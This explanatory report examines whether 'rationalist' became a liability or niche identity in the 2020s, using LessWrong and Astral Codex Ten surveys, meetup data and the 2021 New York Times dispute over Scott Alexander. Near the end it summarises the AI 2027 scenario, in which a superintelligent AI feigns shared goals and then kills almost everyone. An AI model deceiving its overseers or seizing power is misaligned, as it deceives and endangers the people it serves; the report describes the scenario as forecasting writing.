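# Whether "rationalist" became a liability or a niche identity in the 2020s

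## The rationalist community and what it would mean for its name to be a liability

The rationalists are an intellectual and social community that formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs about human reasoning and its errors. Its members want to hold more accurate beliefs and get better at reaching their goals. They draw on probability theory and on psychological research into cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The community did much to start the field of AI safety, which covers research and policy work to prevent severe harm from AI.

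Its founding writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. In 2006 he began posting on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and others. In 2009, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* recounts, he moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and seeded it with the essays he had been writing almost daily. These essays, known as the Sequences, teach many ideas, including Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a belief.

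The worry about AI came before the essays on reasoning. Yudkowsky had helped create an AI nonprofit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and around 2001 he set up a mailing list, SL4. According to LessWrong's page on its own history, he often expressed frustration there at how badly the other participants thought. A commenter in a 2020 LessWrong thread, *should we stop using the term rationalist*, reconstructed how the two interests connect: a superhuman AI could kill everyone without malice, preventing that takes people who can think about minds and values without confusion, and even very clever people get confused about such things, so someone had to teach them. The interest in AI has lasted. LessWrong's welcome page says the team behind the site works on it mainly to make the outcome of powerful AI good.

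Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's most popular contributors, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013, and much of the community's attention shifted there. LessWrong declined until a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. By then the community also had institutions in Berkeley, California, including Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs LessWrong and a conference campus, came later.

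### Name, community and ideas

People disagree about what the rationalist community is. The blog post *Rationalists* (2026) quotes an essay, *Child's Play*, that lets the reader choose among three descriptions: a major intellectual movement, a nerdy Bay Area subculture, or a small network of friends and lovers. Ten years earlier, Alexander, an insider, had compared the rationalists to a religious denomination in *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*. People who already had similar temperaments, many of them programmers and mathematicians, rallied around Yudkowsky's blog. Liking the blog predicted many other things about a person, and somebody coined the word "rationalist" for those who liked it. The group then developed its own jargon, jokes, foods and manners. In his account, no single belief defines membership. Alexander knew plenty of rationalists who were not transhumanists (people who hope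 to overcome human limits through technology), and plenty of transhumanists who were not rationalists.

He wrote as a fond member and granted that most of the group shared certain philosophical assumptions, including utilitarianism. A critic may fairly think those assumptions matter more than he allowed. But his history explains why "rationalist" came to cover a name, a community and a body of ideas, and why a person can use the name, belong to the community or hold the ideas without doing the other two.

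In Britain, the name "rationalist" has a history separate from this community. An older movement used it for someone who puts reason above religious authority. According to Humanists UK (2025), which absorbed the Rationalist Association that year, the association's magazine had "Rationalist" in its title by 1894, more than a century before LessWrong existed. People can also belong to the community without using the name. *i am a rationalist*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, is by someone who describes themselves as a fairly central example of what people mean by the word, but who had declined it for most of their life. Others accept at least the community's most basic ideas while disliking the community. In a discussion headed *distancing ea from rationality is foolish*, one commenter insisted that nobody in the dispute denied the value of reasoning well, but thought that rationalists were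 often not very rational in practice and were too open to racism and sexism.

The rationalist name, community and ideas can each cause someone trouble. A scandal at a rationalist group house might end a friendship, and colleagues might mock someone for predicting extinction. The first harm comes from the community and the second from an idea, so renaming the rationalists would prevent neither.

### Effective altruism is a separate name

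Much of the evidence that people offer about "rationalist" concerns a different label, effective altruism (EA), the movement to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. EA and the rationalist community share members, donors and a concern with AI, and LessWrong helped EA grow. Yet the EA Forum's *Rationality community* page treats the rationalists as a distinct group with its own website and leading authors. Alexander also separated the two in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019). He sent readers who wanted rationality to LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, and those who wanted effective altruism to other organisations, such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income.

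The two names also imply different commitments. One participant in the 2020 thread sympathised with effective altruists but would not use their name, believing that only people who give a tenth of their income to the movement's causes have earned it. Others objected that a career could count too. Another participant, who was active in a local EA group, found surprisingly few LessWrong readers there. People can call themselves rationalists without making a pledge, and no organisation could take the name away from them.

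The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, disgracing its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and its most famous adherent. A year later, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Many people in the technology industry blamed directors with ties to effective altruism.

Someone who stopped using the label "effective altruist" after those events may have had excellent reasons, but that decision is weak evidence about whether "rationalist" became a liability. Some of the damage surely spread, since outsiders often take the two groups for one, but judging how much requires evidence about the rationalists themselves.

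### An awkward name from the start

LessWrong users were questioning the name "rationalist" within the site's first months. The opening post of *What's in a name?*, a 2009 thread, conceded that the word might presume too much. One participant thought the question was worth weeks of work because a major news outlet would someday write about the site and repeat whatever its members called themselves, which would slightly influence the public's impression. Another thought that if the group ever became a movement, there was an even chance that its opponents would choose its name.

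The most common complaint is that the word sounds like a boast. *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful* gives a good reason why it grates more than other labels. Not everyone wants to be a guitarist or a Christian, but just about everybody wants to be rational, so a group that takes the word for itself seems to deny it to everyone else. The name also invites stock replies, some of which Alexander collected in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, such as that people should not pretend to be Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, or that faith in reason is a religion too. Even a commenter who liked the community's founding values wrote, beneath Alexander's essay *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, that the name had put them off when they first heard it and that they were still scared of applying it to themselves.

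Another problem, as that essay's title suggests, is that philosophers had the word first. To them, a rationalist gives reason priority over the senses as a source of knowledge, and the standard examples are Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Early Modern Rationalism* (2026) notes that none of the three used the label, which followers of Kant later found convenient.) Empiricists instead trace knowledge to experience, and LessWrong leans towards their view. Yudkowsky's *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* lists empiricism as the sixth. Alexander was answering a blogger at Almost Diamonds who had said that she was not a rationalist because she was an empiricist, and had accused the movement of thinking when it ought to study. He replied that the two rationalisms shared only a name.

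The community's own advice also weighed against taking a name at all. In February 2009, the month LessWrong opened, Paul Graham, a programmer and investor whom many of its members read, published *Keep Your Identity Small*. Graham (2009) argued that people cannot argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity, because they are then partisans by definition. He used this to explain why arguments about religion go nowhere and why programmers quarrel so badly over their favourite languages. He advised people who want to think clearly to let as few things as possible into their identity, and concluded, "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." He allowed a possible exception for "scientist", because that label commits people only to following the evidence. A defender of "rationalist" could claim the same exception, but Alexander's description of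 a tribe with its own foods and jokes makes that claim hard to sustain.

LessWrong users took up the advice. A post called *Suggestion* especially recommended Graham's essay, and in the comments on *Keep Your Identity Fluid* a reader described a habit of watching for group loyalties that might cloud judgement. In the 2009 naming thread, some users wanted no group name at all because they thought one would only bring out tribal instincts. They thought "Less Wrong reader" was enough.

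The favourite compromise was "aspiring rationalist", which admits that the speaker is not yet fully rational. Alexander offered it to the Almost Diamonds blogger as proof of the movement's humility. It never replaced "rationalist". People found it clumsy in conversation, and it kept the noun that caused the trouble. *i am a rationalist* argued that it could succeed only if members corrected every outsider every time, which would make them very annoying. Other proposals were no more successful. The 2009 thread produced "cartographers", the 2020 thread produced "aspirationalist", and *Let's Rename Ourselves The "Metacognitive Movement"* proposed a name that refers to thinking about thinking. When another thread asked *what should rationalists call themselves*, one commenter was bothered instead by the loose clustering of people and ideas, which a new name would not change.

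Reluctance to use the name predates every scandal of the 2020s. In 2019 Alexander reported that only 13% of commenters on his blog identified as rationalists, and he did not treat it as a crisis. A person who says "I wouldn't call myself a rationalist" may be avoiding a bad reputation, following Graham, or simply finding the word pompous.

### What would count as evidence

For the name to be a liability, it must have harmed someone in a way that the same words or conduct under another name would not have. A controlled comparison would settle the question. Two people would make the same argument about AI to similar audiences, only one of which knew its speaker as a rationalist, and that speaker would get a worse hearing. Such pairs are rare in public life. Weaker evidence would include an employer who does not object to a candidate's views but rejects the candidate over the label, or people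 who keep the same friends and opinions but drop the name and cite its reputation as the reason. Evidence of a change over time would also help, because many people avoided the name from the beginning.

A niche identity is a name that a small group uses willingly and that few people outside it recognise or adopt. The evidence for this would be that people, including newcomers, call themselves rationalists when they could avoid the word, and that gatherings advertise under it, while most strangers don't recognise it. It would count against this answer if members abandoned the name or if it became widely known.

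"Rationalist" can be both a liability and a niche identity, because a name that people use comfortably within a community may count against them outside it. A commenter in the 2020 thread used the word freely with a girlfriend and with like-minded people on Tumblr, but would never have introduced themselves that way to an outsider. The same commenter suspected that "utilitarian" would go down just as badly with strangers, so the problem may only have been that the word sounded odd. Status also matters. *i am a rationalist* explains that its author came to accept the name partly because they had gained enough status for others to see them as an individual, which suggests that the name might hurt a student more than a well-known writer.

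Both descriptions could also be wrong. The word might survive mainly as shorthand for a recognisable set of people who feel little loyalty to it, and any harm they suffer might come from their opinions about AI or from how some of them have behaved, rather than from the name.

Hostile uses of the name are easy to find but hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher tells a committee of legislators that governments should limit the largest AI training runs, and an investor who would lose money from such limits replies that she is a rationalist and that rationalists are a cult. He opposed the limits before he knew of her ties to the community. If she had given the same testimony without those ties, he would have called her a doomer, the usual insult for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction. His attack shows that he thought the name would discredit her, but not that it lost her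 any support. To show that, one would need to find a legislator who was inclined to agree with her until he heard the name.

The Almost Diamonds blogger's criticism comes closer to showing that the name was a liability. She accused the rationalists of contempt for evidence, an attitude their founding texts reject. She seems to have based this largely on the dictionary definition of "rationalist", so the group might have avoided her main complaint under another name. She also said that the movement appealed mostly to young white men and libertarians, which a different name would not have addressed.

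## Who still uses the name: surveys, meetups and gatherings

The 13% figure that Scott Alexander gave in July 2019 came from a survey of his readers, presumably the one he had run that January. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* lists 8,171 responses. His forms did not use the word "rationalist" on its own. One form included the question "Do you identify as a Less Wronger or 'aspiring rationalist'?" Another version, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey*, included the same question in a list of possible affiliations, along with transhumanism, social justice, effective altruism and neoreaction, a far-right movement hostile to democracy.

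A yes could therefore mean that someone spent a lot of time on LessWrong or that they accepted the humbler form of the name. Someone who considered themselves a rationalist but had drifted away from the site might have answered either way.

Alexander's 13% also referred to commenters, who were a small and unusual part of his readership. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), only 99 of 5,335 respondents said they commented at least weekly. The most frequent commenters were well to the right of everyone else, averaging 6.3 on a ten-point political scale, against 4.5 for readers who never commented. Alexander noticed a similar gap years later on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that replaced Slate Star Codex in 2021. Its comment section seemed to him full of people demanding harsh punishments, but in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), 86% of respondents wanted no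 jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

So the share of rationalists among all readers could have been quite different. If 13% did hold for everyone who took the 2019 survey, it would come to about 1,060 people, nearly as many as answered the LessWrong census in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. The share could fall as the blog found new readers, even if no rationalist gave up the name.

Alexander gave the figure because people kept confusing his comment section with the rationalist community. In *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*, he wrote that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented on the blog. He compared the blog to a church picnic, which anyone can attend, rather than a monastery, which can expect more of its members because it selects them. He said he wasn't distancing himself from the community and still thought its members were great. One reader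 replied that the blog had made them friendlier to rationalism, and that picnics also win people over.

The identity question continued after the old blog ended, and Astral Codex Ten's *2022 ACX Survey Results* still has entries for LessWrong identity and effective altruism. Alexander's posts announcing the results (*ACX Survey Results 2022*, *ACX Survey Results 2024* and the 2025 post) do not give the percentages, which are in the linked data. In 2025 he wrote instead about Long Covid, architecture and ayahuasca. The 13% dates from just before the 2020s, so on its own it cannot show whether use of the name rose or fell afterwards.

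### The LessWrong census

LessWrong has its own survey, which its users call the census. The table compares its number of responses with that of Alexander's reader surveys. A dash marks a year without a survey.

| Year | LessWrong census | Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | – | 8,077 |
| 2019 | – | 8,171 |
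| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,981 |

The decline in the LessWrong column does not mean the community collapsed. The low point came in 2020, three years after a new team had taken over the site and begun to revive it. Alexander's surveys show a milder mismatch of the same kind, with responses falling from 8,171 in 2019 to 5,975 in 2025 while the blog's readership grew.

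The number of respondents depends heavily on who runs a survey and how hard they promote it. Alexander ran early censuses himself. The organiser of the recent ones is a volunteer who helps rationalist meetups around the world and doesn't work for LessWrong. This organiser advertised the 2023 census in one place at a time to see which brought in the most people, and three quarters of respondents found it through LessWrong. In 2024 the organiser had a busy December and promoted the census less. Alexander can email his own survey to every subscriber.

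The answers from 2023 and 2024 support this explanation. The number of respondents who had taken an earlier census fell only from 166 to 140, while the number of first-timers fell from 349 to 119. Nearly all the decline was among first-timers, whom promotion is most likely to reach. The length of the form explains less. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) describes the organiser's plan to cut it from about 150 questions to fewer than 100, which ought to have raised the response. The organiser later wrote in the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) that someone with more experience of surveys had suggested a limit of about 70.

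People also choose whether to take the surveys, and the keenest are the most likely to respond. Lurkers without an account made up 34% of respondents in *2012 Survey Results* but under 13% in *2022 Survey Results*. The 2022 respondents included 19 people who regularly went to meetups and 11 who regularly ran them, an implausible ratio that the census organiser attributed to who had responded. Adding the LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten totals together would count many people twice, because nearly half of the 2022 LessWrong respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

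Many of the people who answer the census are fairly new to the community. In 2023, 290 of the 525 people who gave a figure had found it within the previous five years, so it was still attracting newcomers when its name was supposedly a liability. Its biggest source of recruits was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky had finished in 2015. The average age of respondents rose from 27 in the early censuses to 32 in 2024, much less than it would have in a group with no newcomers.

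The 2022 census had no direct question about whether respondents called themselves rationalists, but the organiser did ask whether LessWrong was a cult. Of 169 people, 17 answered yes and 46 answered maybe. Some of them were surely joking, since the question came straight after one about strangers in hooded robes.

### Adjacent, postrationalist and "sorta"

The organiser also asked about neighbouring groups, but the question changed between years, which makes the answers hard to compare. In 2022 respondents ticked the communities they belonged to, and effective altruism was chosen by 71% of the 104 people who ticked at least one box, or about 40% of all 186 respondents. In 2023 respondents could answer yes, "sorta" or no for each community, and 28% said yes to effective altruism while another 35% chose "sorta". The drop from about 40% to 28% could easily come from the new middle option rather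 than a loss of support.

The census is also one of the few sources of numbers on postrationalists, who think the community undervalues intuition, emotion and ritual. Few respondents have adopted this rival label. In 2023, 21 of 534 (4%) considered themselves part of post-rationality, and 66 more (12%) said "sorta". For TPOT, the loose Twitter scene, and its festival Vibecamp, 30 of 533 said yes and 39 said "sorta". These figures probably understate how many people left the rationalists for either scene, since people who have lost interest in LessWrong are unlikely to fill in its census.

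A much more common way to keep a slight distance from the label is to call oneself "rationalist-adjacent". The organiser of the 2025 census expected the phrase to come up and specifically invited people who thought of themselves as "not really a rationalist", joking that they would make a fantastic control group. The invitation suggests that the community has many near-members and no clear boundary to keep them out.

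Effective altruists have the same problem and have addressed it more directly. One of their surveys included the question "Could you, however loosely, be described as 'an EA'?" A note explained that the question was about the existing identity, and that being altruistic and caring about effectiveness were not enough for a yes. Alexander's question had no such note on the forms quoted above, so readers who liked the ideas had to guess whether that counted.

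Researchers can roughly estimate the number of effective altruists by comparing survey responses with a membership list. In 2018 the Giving What We Can pledge had about 4,400 members, and 843 people who took that year's EA Survey said they were among them, a response rate of 19%. If all effective altruists had responded at the same rate, there would have been about 13,000 of them. The team that ran the survey distrusted this estimate because many people who have taken the pledge may not be engaged in the EA community or identify with it. Rationalists have no comparable list of members, so even this rough method can't be used for them.

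Outsiders' recognition of the name is even harder to measure with a reader survey, since everyone who takes one has already found the blog or the forum. One estimate is that 6.7% of American adults have heard of effective altruism. Recognition of "rationalist" would be harder to poll accurately, because many people would think they recognised the word when they only knew its ordinary meaning.

### What people turn up to

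Attending an event is better evidence of attachment than ticking a box on a survey, because it takes an evening or a plane ticket. The community's main ritual is Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches. Nearly 500 people attended the one in Berkeley in December 2025. In the 2022 census, 21% of respondents had been to a Solstice, compared with 18% in 2023. In both years, about two in five had been to a LessWrong meetup, and about one in six had dated or were dating someone they met through the community. The proportions held steady even though three times as many people answered in 2023, so they are less likely to reflect one unusual group of respondents.

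Volunteers in many cities also host gatherings for Alexander's readers on a shared schedule, which he publishes under the heading Meetups Everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a call for organisers for the spring 2026 round, the round's times and places, and a separate notice for a meetup in Zagreb. LessOnline, a festival for bloggers and their readers, takes place at the Berkeley conference campus run by LessWrong's parent organisation.

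These events are good evidence that the community is active, but weaker evidence that people still use the name, because none of the three has "rationalist" in its title. Someone can go to an Astral Codex Ten meetup because they like the blog, and can take a friend to a Solstice without explaining what a rationalist is. The organisers may not have chosen these titles to avoid the word, since a blog meetup naturally takes the name of the blog.

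People in the community routinely use the word "rationalist", often as an adjective. The 2023 census asked about "rationalist-style" Solstices. Alexander has described living on a street with five other rationalist families and a small rationalist school, in a region where the community has its own parties, dating sites, holidays and choir. He uses the word here mostly to identify a group of people. Few of his neighbours would probably object to it, however they might identify themselves on a survey.

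### Why people decline

The fullest account of embarrassment about an association with rationalism is *Rat Traps*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk by Sheon Han, who had followed rationalist blogs since 2015 but never went to a meetup or took part in LessWrong. Han wrote that admitting to reading these blogs can feel like a social misstep in liberal or progressive circles. This is a strong claim, because reading a blog commits a person to much less than using its community's name.

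Han gave two reasons. One is that rationalists have a reputation for being libertarian, which Han thought the evidence contradicted. In the 2024 Astral Codex Ten survey, about 20% of respondents called themselves libertarian, against 35% who chose "liberal" and 30% "social democratic". Han described this survey as the closest thing to a census of the community, but it covers a blog's readers, and Alexander's 2019 figure suggests that many of them would not call themselves rationalists. The LessWrong census comes closer to the core of the community, and its results give the reputation more support. Libertarians were the largest group in 2022, at 34%, and still made up 28% in 2024. Conservatives made up 5% or less throughout.

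The other reason is that some self-described members take seriously what Han called insidious ideas. Han's example was the philosopher Nick Land, an inspiration for the neoreactionaries. As Han argued, outsiders may judge any group with open membership by its worst fans, but the census suggests that the problem goes beyond a few fans. In 2022 respondents rated their view of "human biodiversity" from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The phrase usually refers to the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. At least a quarter of the 153 who answered gave it a 4 or a 5. A progressive reader who kept quiet about the blogs after learning this would be reacting to opinions that many members hold rather than to the name.

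Other people decline the name because they think it comes with compulsory beliefs. Under Alexander's 2019 post, one commenter complained that nobody could be a proper rationalist without also accepting AI risk, effective altruism and possibly cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Another replied that the harshest coherent arguments against all three came from inside the community. A third passed on a Tumblr joke that anyone who announces that they hate Yudkowsky and want full communism will only convince the local rationalists that they are a rationalist trying to make friends. The complaint exaggerates how widely members share these commitments. Only 5 of 172 people in the 2022 census had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, and in 2023, 37% did not consider themselves effective altruists even loosely.

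Han's own interest faded out of boredom. The writing had become repetitive, full of stock phrases such as "updating" and "epistemic status", and its authors kept citing one another. Han thought the community was turning into a fandom, which is less edgy than a cult. Han also recalled that well-read friends who spent a lot of time online had seemed unaware that these blogs existed. The name would mean nothing to people like that, so using it could hardly be embarrassing unless others present had heard of the rationalists and disapproved of them.

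The most likely explanation for the 87% in Alexander's figure is that most of these people liked a blog but had no particular reason to see themselves as part of its author's community. Embarrassment probably explains little of the figure. People answered the survey in private, and Alexander removed email addresses and some sensitive answers before releasing the data, so someone who hid being a rationalist from colleagues could safely have said yes. Modesty is also a poor explanation, because the form offered the humbler "aspiring rationalist".

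That reasoning applies to 2019, before most of the events that might have made the name harmful to use. Alexander's 2017 survey suited this purpose better. He asked readers which communities they belonged to and, separately, what they thought of the rationalist community. Non-members who think well of the community are modest or loosely attached, while those who think badly of it are avoiding something they dislike. Repeating both questions every few years would show which group was growing. It would still not identify people who claim membership on the form but keep quiet about it at work. To find them, he would have to ask everyone who claimed membership whether their colleagues knew.

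## Scott Alexander's move to Substack and the spread of rationalist writing

In the early 2010s, Alexander blogged under his full name, Scott Alexander Siskind. He recalled in *Still Alive* that an interviewer for his dream job in psychiatry had found the blog and asked whether keeping one was irresponsible and unprofessional. He didn't get that job or several others he had counted on, and he nearly had to give up on medicine. He deleted the blog, started a new one without his surname to hide it from colleagues, and found a job the next year. He remembers nothing controversial on the old blog, but his interviewers thought psychiatrists shouldn't have one.

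### The blog comes down

In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, set out to write about Slate Star Codex and the people around it. Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the original pitch was about how he had warned of the coronavirus very early and urged people to wear masks before this was standard advice. Metz had also discovered Alexander's real surname, and the newspaper planned to print it. Alexander objected that psychiatric care suffers when patients can read their doctor's daily thoughts about everything, and he also worried about stalkers.

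On 23 June 2020, Alexander deleted his blog's 1,557 posts and put a protest against the Times in their place, and 513,000 people read it. The same day, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas with a popular blog of his own, called him "the greatest Scott A. of the Internet" in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* and reported that the planned article would be positive. More than 7,000 people signed a petition asking the newspaper to leave out Alexander's surname, including Aaronson, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, and the philosopher Peter Singer. Famous academics were willing at that time to support the best-known rationalist blogger in public.

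The campaign also had critics close to home. One effective altruist found it disheartening, and suggested that people whose side InfoWars takes should probably reflect on where their community is heading. (InfoWars is a site known for conspiracy theories.)

Once he had calmed down, Alexander conceded in *Still Alive* that his death threats were ordinary for the internet and that anonymity made him comfortable but probably wasn't necessary to keep him safe. He apologised for sending a flood of readers' emails to an editor who had to deal with them personally. He also told readers that their conspiracy theories were false, explaining that a fan had suggested the story to a reporter, some guideline apparently required real names, and nobody at the paper had set out to hurt him. He still thought a newspaper should need a good reason to expose a blogger, even if the blogger had no good reason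 to stay anonymous.

Scott Alexander launched Astral Codex Ten on 21 January 2021 on Substack, a platform where writers sell newsletter subscriptions. He signed the first post with his real surname.

### What Metz wrote, and the replies

Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came out on 13 February. *The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, observed that people fighting over the article were debating about half a dozen different questions. One was whether the Times should have revealed who Alexander was, which mattered less now that he had done so himself. Another was whether Metz had misrepresented the blog and the wider rationalist community. That question matters more for this report, because many Times readers were probably encountering the term "rationalist" for the first time.

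Metz called the blog the epicentre of "a community called the Rationalists", who wanted to re-examine the world through cold and careful thought. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes Metz's statement that the voices on the blog included white supremacists and neo-fascists. Much of the rest of Metz's article linked Alexander to people and opinions that Times readers would dislike. Alexander answered four of these charges.

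The most serious dispute concerned race. Metz wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and then described Murray's views on race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray on a different point, that telling poor people to learn to code is no answer to poverty and a guaranteed income would be better. The passage he quoted doesn't mention race, which supports his account, but it does discuss how far heredity explains differences between social classes. The agreement was therefore somewhat closer to Murray's best-known subject than Alexander's reply implied. Some effective altruists later asked why, if Alexander rejected the idea of genetic differences in intelligence between races, he had never said so plainly.

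Another charge was that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He made the comparison in 2014, but he said he meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed out the line and asked people to stop quoting it out of context.

Metz also portrayed Alexander as a poor ally to women in technology. Alexander stood by his view that most of the gender gap in technology arises because girls lose interest in the subject by high school, and denied that women are any worse at mathematics. The article connected him to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley such as the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He described himself as a Democrat who had voted for Biden.

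Aaronson (2021), who had spent many hours helping Metz and had urged reluctant rationalists to talk to him, published fourteen objections to the article. He complained that its word choices and omissions made innocent facts look sinister, and that anyone would sound shady under the same treatment, though he did not accuse Metz of making false statements. The article put quotation marks around "Bayesian reasoning", for instance, as though it were a dubious practice the group had invented. It mentioned that Alexander had once linked to Nick Land, but not that he had done so before Land became a neoreactionary.

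Aaronson was probably bothered most that the Times article never mentioned the community's early alarm about covid. Metz had told him in June that this alarm was part of why he wanted to write the story. Aaronson named the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper among the rationalists who had been right about the danger in early 2020, and right about masks and airborne spread while officials struggled to catch up.

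Aaronson thought the article's thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He half accepted this, since people who learn to think for themselves will sometimes think bad things, but he judged the benefit worth the risk. He also argued that independent thinking can lead people out of extremism, and that Alexander was able to talk some of his readers out of voting for Trump because he treated right-wing views charitably. Neither man offered a count, so it is impossible to say whether the blog moved more readers towards the far right or away from it.

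Most of the other commentators disliked the article but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Boing Boing (2021) called it a mess that relied on implication, but said the story of technology titans and the far right was serious and deserved better. Smith thought it fed a mistaken stereotype of Silicon Valley as full of right-wingers. At Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias called it terrible but found Alexander's explanation of it too conspiratorial. He had a point. In January Alexander had denied that anyone at the Times bore him ill will, at least at first. In February he wrote that the paper had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest, citing warnings from people "in the know". The hostile article was new evidence, but it doesn't show why the paper published it.

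At least one writer who had known the community since its beginnings found nothing especially objectionable in the piece, and felt almost alone in that view.

Quillette (2021), a magazine sympathetic to Alexander, bluntly explained the article's appeal by saying that a blogger who stops and starts again is not news, but a group of weird people called "Rationalists" who say weird things will get clicks. If that is right, the name helped turn a blog's varied readership into a group with a collective character, so that one commenter's opinions could reflect on another. Aaronson's last objection gives an example. Metz wrote that the founders of the AI company DeepMind believed, "like the Rationalists", that AI could turn against humanity, and the comparison made an ordinary worry about safety sound like the doctrine of a sect. Still, all four of Alexander's charges would have been just as damaging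 if Metz had made them about "the Slate Star Codex crowd".

Aaronson described himself as someone who knew the community without ever really being part of it. The article's only personal detail about him was that he had stayed in a rationalist group house (for about two nights, with his wife and children). The affair convinced him that he would probably never join, because he thought rationalists like to form walled gardens where they can say risky things to one another, and he preferred to say only what he could say to everybody. The article's hostility was not the reason. Though he declined the name "rationalist," he made a small professional sacrifice to defend the people who used it, announcing two days later that he would not work with Metz again, even on a story about quantum computing.

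### What it did to his readership and income

Alexander lost money and a job before the article appeared. He estimated the lost advertising and Patreon income at a five-digit sum. His employer was tentatively willing to keep him, but strangers were already calling to get him fired, and he doubted that he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure, so he resigned. These losses resulted from exposure. A psychiatrist with an equally popular gardening blog might have received fewer hostile calls, but would have had the same trouble with patients.

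The move to Substack probably made up for the loss. The company had persuaded Alexander that he could earn decent money there, which also gave him the confidence to open a low-cost psychiatric practice. In his reply to the Times, he said he had moved to Substack and "made a lot of money", but he gave no figure. Quillette called the deal lucrative. The deal came before the Times article, so the article did not cause it, but the earlier quarrel probably helped, because half a million people had just read his protest.

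The effect on Alexander's readership is harder to judge. The blog kept gaining readers, even though fewer of them answered his surveys. In the Harper's Magazine essay *Child's Play* (2026), Sam Kriss reported regular meetups of Alexander's readers in about two hundred cities and called him "a titanic figure" among rationalists. However, newsletter subscribers already like the author, so Alexander's success on Substack cannot show how the name "rationalist" affected people who never subscribed.

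Alexander had expected the article to harm mostly other people, and he apologised to his friends, family, patients and communities for what he thought would be "a difficult and awkward few weeks". Aaronson doubted that it would do lasting harm. Both seem to have been right about the blog, but the community's resentment lasted longer. In March 2024, ZMD was still asking the reporter critical questions in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*.

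### Reaching general readers

Two months after the Times article, Julia Galef published *The Scout Mindset*, a popular book that contrasts soldiers, who defend the opinions they already have, with scouts, who want to find out what is true. Galef had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist organisation, in 2012 and helped lead it until 2016, when she left to write. Neither the book's title nor its subtitle, *Why Some People See Things Clearly and Others Don't*, includes the word "rationalist". New York magazine profiled her as "The Tech Elite's Favorite Pop Intellectual", and The Wall Street Journal headed its review "How to 'Update' Beliefs", using one of the rationalist community's favourite verbs without naming the community.

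The chronology suggests that Galef and her publisher were not avoiding the word "rationalist" because its reputation had been damaged. She had already presented the scout and the soldier in a TED talk in February 2016, years before the Times article. She also had an audience outside the community, having joined the board of a New York sceptics' group in 2010 and started a podcast with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci the same year. Publishers have little reason to put the name of a Bay Area subculture on the cover of a book for the general public, whatever the name's reputation.

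Steven Pinker's book *Rationality*, from the same year, is weaker evidence that the community's ideas were spreading. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist, and errors of judgement are a standard subject in his field. He and Yudkowsky both learned about cognitive biases by reading the psychologists who discovered them. Even Galef, a member of the community, drew on older sources. She credited the philosopher Richard Foley and the sociologist Max Weber for the distinction between having accurate beliefs and choosing effective actions.

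The pandemic raises the same difficulty. In March 2020 Alexander reviewed the medical literature on masks and concluded, against official American guidance at the time, that they probably protected people under certain conditions. Official advice later moved the same way, but this does not show that officials or the public got the idea from him, since other people could read the same studies. Direct testimony supports only one effect, which is that the community's record attracted a Times reporter.

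*AI 2027* is a clearer case of reach, because it is a single document with known authors. Alexander wrote it with the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It narrates the near future month by month. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human goals while it brings prosperity and cures most diseases. The AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. At publication, *AI 2027* named 2027 as the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, although its authors' median estimates were somewhat later.

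A forecasting project published the scenario under its own name. Pinker opened a long essay in 2026 with the scenario's ending and introduced Alexander as a "psychiatrist and blogger extraordinaire". Someone could read the whole scenario, and Pinker's first objections to it, without learning about rationalists.

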